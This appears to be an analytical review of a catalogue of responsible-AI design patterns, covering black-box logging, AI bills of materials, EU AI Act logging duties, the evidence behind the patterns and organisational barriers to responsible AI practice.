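The record is also unprotected until it reaches the blockchain, which Xu and colleagues say takes about an hour on Bitcoin. A car that logs 100 readings a second would log 360,000 in that time, and someone with access to the car could alter them. The car therefore needs a tamper-resistant recorder even with a blockchain.

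Personal data, such as a black box log showing where a driver went and how they drove, are harder to handle because nobody can delete the record. European data protection law gives people a right to have such data erased in some circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent record. Encryption helps only partly. Xu and colleagues warn that the encrypted data stay on the blockchain forever, that anyone who keeps the key keeps access, and that future computers may break the encryption.

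They also describe a better design, which stores only a hash on the blockchain and keeps the raw data elsewhere. A company can then delete the data when a driver is entitled to request deletion. But a company can also delete data it wants to hide, and the data can't be recovered from the hash. An insurer or accident investigator should therefore hold a separate copy of the data from any collision.

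In many cases, a signed database would be enough. A manufacturer could sign every entry and send a hash of the whole log to a regulator and an insurer each night. The manufacturer could still rewrite an old entry and sign it again, but the log would then no longer match the hashes already sent. This is simpler and faster than a blockchain, but it depends on the regulator and insurer keeping and checking the hashes, and on the manufacturer handing over the log.

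The article allows this approach, saying that black box data could go into a blockchain-based log or cloud storage and treating the choice as a design decision. It is stricter about the bill of materials, for which the March preprint says immutable infrastructure "is needed". The full catalogue says only that such infrastructure "can" store it, which is more sensible. A blockchain is worth considering when several organisations must write to the same record and cannot agree on who should keep it, which isn't a problem for a manufacturer that only wants to track its own models.

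### Component records and logging by late 2026

For its bill of materials, the article cites a list of minimum elements that the US Department of Commerce published in 2021. In July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced that list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which it wrote with 17 partner organisations. The additions include a hash for each component, a digital signature from the record's author, and the stage at which the author generated the record. The guidance applies to AI software but leaves out the extra elements that AI may need.

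The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published guidance on those extra elements in May. Its seven groups of information cover the record itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. The entry for a model includes its producer, version, hash and lineage, such as the earlier model that developers fine-tuned to make it. In the collision case, the lineage could lead past the supplier to the company that trained the original model. The elements are not mandatory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 group calls a bill of materials for AI "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

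Architects can use an existing file format. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023).

Keeping the list complete is harder. Trent (2026) argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that AI coding tools routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional bill of materials. A team can catch some of these by comparing a list made from the source code with one made from the finished software. CISA reports that a growing number of organisations generate and analyse bills of materials, but this finding covers software in general and does not show how many record their models and training data. In *Software Transparency Is Changing*, Schleifer (2026) introduces an interview with Allan Friedman, a pioneer of these records, about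 how AI complicates the task and what organisations should do with the data.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Trent.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 (postponed from 2 August 2026) for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 (postponed from 2 August 2027) for AI in products under Annex I. The amendment that postponed these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key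 Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

Article 12 probably does not bind the makers of self-driving cars directly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the August 2028 date covers products in section A of Annex I, whereas the EU's vehicle approval rules are in section B. The AI Act affects those rules indirectly through Articles 102 to 109, which require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

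Article 12 is also looser than the ethical black box. It does not require the log to be immutable, and it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the database searched. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. The ethical black box covers part of this by recording the driver as well as the system. If a car can hand control back to the driver, the log should show when the car asked the driver to take over and when the driver did.

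## How the article differs from the full catalogue, and what evidence supports the patterns

The full catalogue contains 55 patterns, including the same 14 product patterns as the article. Lu and colleagues added 24 governance patterns, which are rules and structures for an industry, organisation or team, with eight at each level. They also added 17 process patterns, which are practices for developers, from requirements to operation. These counts match the headings of the version in ACM Computing Surveys (April 2024).

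| | Article | Full catalogue (journal version) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Architects and developers | Also regulators, executives and buyers of AI |
| Scope | 14 product patterns | 24 governance, 17 process and 14 product patterns |
| Sources | Academic papers | 205 academic items and 69 from industry, government and other organisations |
| Principles | Seven, from a Harvard study | Eight, from the Australian government |
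| Grouping of product patterns | By state in the system's life | By system layer |
| Known uses | For nine of the 14 (September preprint) | For 13 of the 14 |
| Length | 9 pages | 35 pages |

The catalogue's non-academic sources cover what companies do, but the search for them was fairly shallow. The researchers took results only from the first ten pages of Google and counted each company once, so 13 Microsoft tools became a single item. The academic search was more thorough, starting from highly cited papers on each principle in five databases and following the citations from there.

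An architect should still start with the article. Both texts include the lifecycle diagram, but only the article explains it state by state, and only the article has the summary table. The table matters because the catalogue's paragraphs on the ethical digital twin and the ethical sandbox mention no drawbacks. Without the table, an architect comparing these two patterns would have to look up the longer entries on the catalogue's website.

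The catalogue's layers are useful for dividing up the work. Only three patterns belong to the deployed system: the AI mode switcher, the multi-model decision-maker and homogeneous redundancy. Four belong to the supply chain that produces its components, and the other seven to the infrastructure that supports it in operation. A car maker, for example, could give most of those seven to the team that runs its testing and monitoring platforms.

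### What an architect misses by using the article alone

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to run on a fixed loop between two buildings. An architect working from the article might test the perception component in a sandbox, then add a kill switch and an ethical black box. These are sensible choices, but in making them the architect assumes that the shuttle needs AI.

The catalogue's AI suitability assessment is a way to test that assumption. Lu and colleagues point out that a design based on simple rules is often easier and cheaper to build, and may be more predictable. On a fixed loop, the hospital might need only a vehicle that follows a guide strip and stops for any obstacle, with no trained model to sandbox or switch off.

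If the hospital chooses AI, an attendant on board and an operator in a control room could each assume that the other will press the kill switch. The catalogue's role-level accountability contract sets out who is responsible for what, and who must answer for it when the system goes wrong.

Another governance pattern, fault tree analysis, shows why this matters. The team draws a diagram of the smaller events that could lead to a failure. Here, the shuttle fails to stop if the switch doesn't work or if nobody presses it in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the switch works 99.9% of the time and someone presses it in time in 90% of emergencies. If the two are independent, the shuttle stops in 89.9% of emergencies. A switch that fails a tenth as often would add less than 0.1 percentage points, while clear duties and training that raised the rate of timely presses to 99% would add about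 nine.

The governance patterns have weaknesses too. Lu and colleagues warn that accountability contracts may stress employees and that fault trees represent time poorly, which is a serious limit when the danger is pressing an emergency stop too late. Their example of an accountability contract is a template for sharing Australian government data, which has little in common with an emergency stop.

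### Later versions of the catalogue

The online catalogue has kept changing. By September 2025, Lu and colleagues had replaced "ethical" with "RAI", for responsible AI, in many of the pattern names. The ethical black box became the RAI black box, and the ethics committee became the RAI risk committee. Another page on CSIRO's site, *System-level Product Design Patterns*, still lists the 14 patterns under their old names, so a reader can easily mistake one pattern for two.

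The website also has new headings for patterns of interaction between people and AI, and for patterns that serve a single principle. Some of the single-principle patterns probably date from early 2023, when the group listed more product patterns, such as a fairness assessor and a discrimination mitigator. These additions partly fill a gap in the article, whose 14 patterns include no dedicated tool for measuring or reducing bias.

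Another addition maps the patterns to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An architect can use the mapping to find patterns relevant to a legal duty, but adopting a pattern does not by itself establish compliance.

The website shares some of its text with the group's book on the patterns. It also includes a reference architecture, a template design that connects most of the patterns across the three layers. An architect can use it to see where a validator or a black box fits, which is hard to work out from the article's separate descriptions.

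The group has since extended the approach to AI agents. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2025), which Lu and colleagues list as a related project, collects architectural patterns for agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current chatbots. Yue Liu is the first of its eight authors, and Xu is another.

### What a known use shows

The most common evidence for the 14 patterns is the known use. A known use shows that someone has built a similar mechanism, but not that the mechanism makes a system more responsible. To show that, a researcher would need to compare systems with and without the pattern, or at least the same system before and after adding it.

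Lu and colleagues cite Fastcase AI Sandbox, a data-analysis platform, for the ethical sandbox, but it is weak evidence for the pattern. Their description mentions a secure environment but no ethical margin or watchdog timer. It also gives a car maker little evidence about whether a sandbox would catch a perception component that misses cyclists.

Other known uses, such as Waymo's redundant brakes and Tesla's Autopilot controls, fit better and show that the mechanisms are practical in real cars. They don't show how many collisions the mechanisms prevent, or whether spending the same money on something else would have prevented more.

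The global-view auditor has no named product in either text. This is a particular problem because its task, identifying which of several systems is wrong, is among the hardest in the collection. An architect should treat the pattern as a research proposal.

### The chatbot study and an expert survey

The group tried out the catalogue on a business problem in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They went through the stages of building a chatbot with IBM Watson Assistant, from planning to monitoring. At each stage they listed the tasks, the people involved and the risks, then recommended patterns to reduce those risks. One author worked at Westpac, an Australian bank.

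At the planning stage, for example, one risk is a chatbot with an offensive name or tone. The authors recommend a risk assessment and ethical user stories, which are short statements of what a particular user needs. In their example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team then turns the story into a requirement it can check, such as offering every response in several languages.

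The summary table recommends 22 different patterns, but only three of them are among the article's 14:

- The AI mode switcher has developers approve any settings that machine learning suggests before the chatbot uses them.
- The co-versioning registry links the conversation designs to the chatbot's settings.
- The ethical black box keeps the monitoring data, including chat histories, for experts or auditors to review.

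Eight of the others are governance patterns and nine are process patterns. The last two, k-fold cross-validation and blind testing, are evaluation methods the authors added to the catalogue during the study. This suggests that an architect with only the article would have missed most of the advice the group considered relevant. The study also applied the mode switcher pattern loosely, using it to mean a developer's review before release rather than a switch used while the system runs.

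The study shows that people who know the catalogue well can match its patterns to plausible risks. Lu and colleagues conclude that it demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness, but they don't report that a team followed the recommendations, and they didn't measure any outcomes, such as the number of offensive answers or privacy breaches before and after using the patterns. They also chose both the risks and the remedies, so the study was unlikely to reveal a risk that the catalogue handles badly. The catalogue's journal version, published more than a year later, still lists validation in industrial projects as future work.

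Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh (2023), who are outside the group, also build on the article in *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines*. They argue that its patterns lack components for monitoring a system from end to end. The criticism is only partly fair, since the continuous ethical validator does some of this monitoring, but the article leaves out earlier stages such as collecting and cleaning data. Al Harbi and colleagues propose several new patterns, including one for detecting ethical drift and one for reducing bias.

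The researchers say a survey of experts validated their proposals. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and name eight organisations that took part. The percentages they report, such as 62.5% and 12.5%, are all multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably about eight respondents. The questions about current practice covered topics such as audits, privacy rules and supplier contracts. Half the respondents said their organisation audited its data and systems regularly. Answers like these can show that practice needs to improve, but not that the bias-mitigation pattern reduces bias.

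One survey respondent named a responsible AI pattern catalogue as a tool for identifying risks, which is a small sign that people use the catalogue. But CSIRO was one of the eight organisations, so the respondent may have been a colleague of the catalogue's authors.

### Whether missing guidance is the main problem

The most serious objection to the approach is that developers may already know roughly what to do but lack the time, money or authority to do it. If so, a better description of the ethical sandbox will change very little.

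The best evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines so short that they can check for bias only superficially, and start-ups have even more trouble finding resources. The reviewers conclude that good practice depends less on any single tool than on whether an organisation creates the conditions to sustain it.

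For example, if management allows one week before launch, a team with a single test vehicle can't complete the 250 hours of sandbox runs needed for a margin of 1 in 1,000, even if the vehicle runs day and night. An architect who understands the pattern perfectly may still have to drop it or accept a much weaker result.

However, the review also supports the group's starting point. In more than 100 of the studies, researchers report that existing guidance and tools are too abstract to apply to real development. Many also find that the tools focus on a model's outputs and neglect other stages of development. The 14 patterns partly address both complaints. But practitioners also want guidance specific to their own field, and the article provides this mainly for cars.

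Lack of knowledge is a problem too. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured. A team like that could set a continuous ethical validator to monitor the wrong thing, and more time and money would help only if some of it went to training.

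These counts measure how often researchers report a problem, not how much harm it does. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and interviewees may find it easier to blame a budget than their own skills. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. The review gives strong evidence that organisational barriers are common, but it can't show whether removing them would improve AI systems more than better technical guidance would.

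The group answers that companies should use governance, process and product patterns together. The full catalogue includes patterns for leadership commitment, ethics training and diverse teams. The article leaves all of these out, so the objection applies much more strongly to it. Even so, a manager who won't pay for testing is unlikely to change their mind because a catalogue recommends leadership commitment.

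Regulation may be more persuasive, since Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often win support by pointing to current or future laws. The website's mapping to the EU AI Act is therefore one of its more practical additions, because an architect can use it to connect a funding request to a legal duty. But the company may then do only enough to satisfy an auditor.

### Patterns as a shared vocabulary

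Some authors defend publishing patterns before anyone has tested them. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes seven untested patterns for medical AI and describes them as a vocabulary for engineers. Stummer points out that the best-known catalogue of software patterns, published in 1994 by four authors nicknamed the Gang of Four, also appeared before systematic studies of its effectiveness. It was valuable because it named problems that programmers already recognised.

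This is a reasonable defence of much of the article. An engineer who suggests "an AI mode switcher with a built-in guard" can convey a fairly complex design in a few words, and colleagues can argue about the details. But a vocabulary works best when names stay the same, and CSIRO's pages now use two sets of names for several of the patterns.

The defence doesn't cover claims about benefits. The table in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* lists "increased safety" as a benefit of homogeneous redundancy, which is a claim about how systems behave and needs its own evidence. Mistakes can also do more harm here, since misplaced confidence in a car's redundant perception models could kill someone, whereas a poor choice among the 1994 patterns usually leaves programmers with code that is awkward to change.

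Two of the article's authors have since made more modest claims for new patterns. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, November 2026), which Xu did not co-write, proposes five "candidate" patterns for helping people understand what AI systems produce. It works through two hypothetical cases, one about an energy technology that AI discovered and the other about public investment. Like the chatbot study, it relies on reasoning without measurements, but Zhu and colleagues state that their cases do not establish empirical effectiveness. "Candidate" would also be a fair label for most of the 14 patterns.
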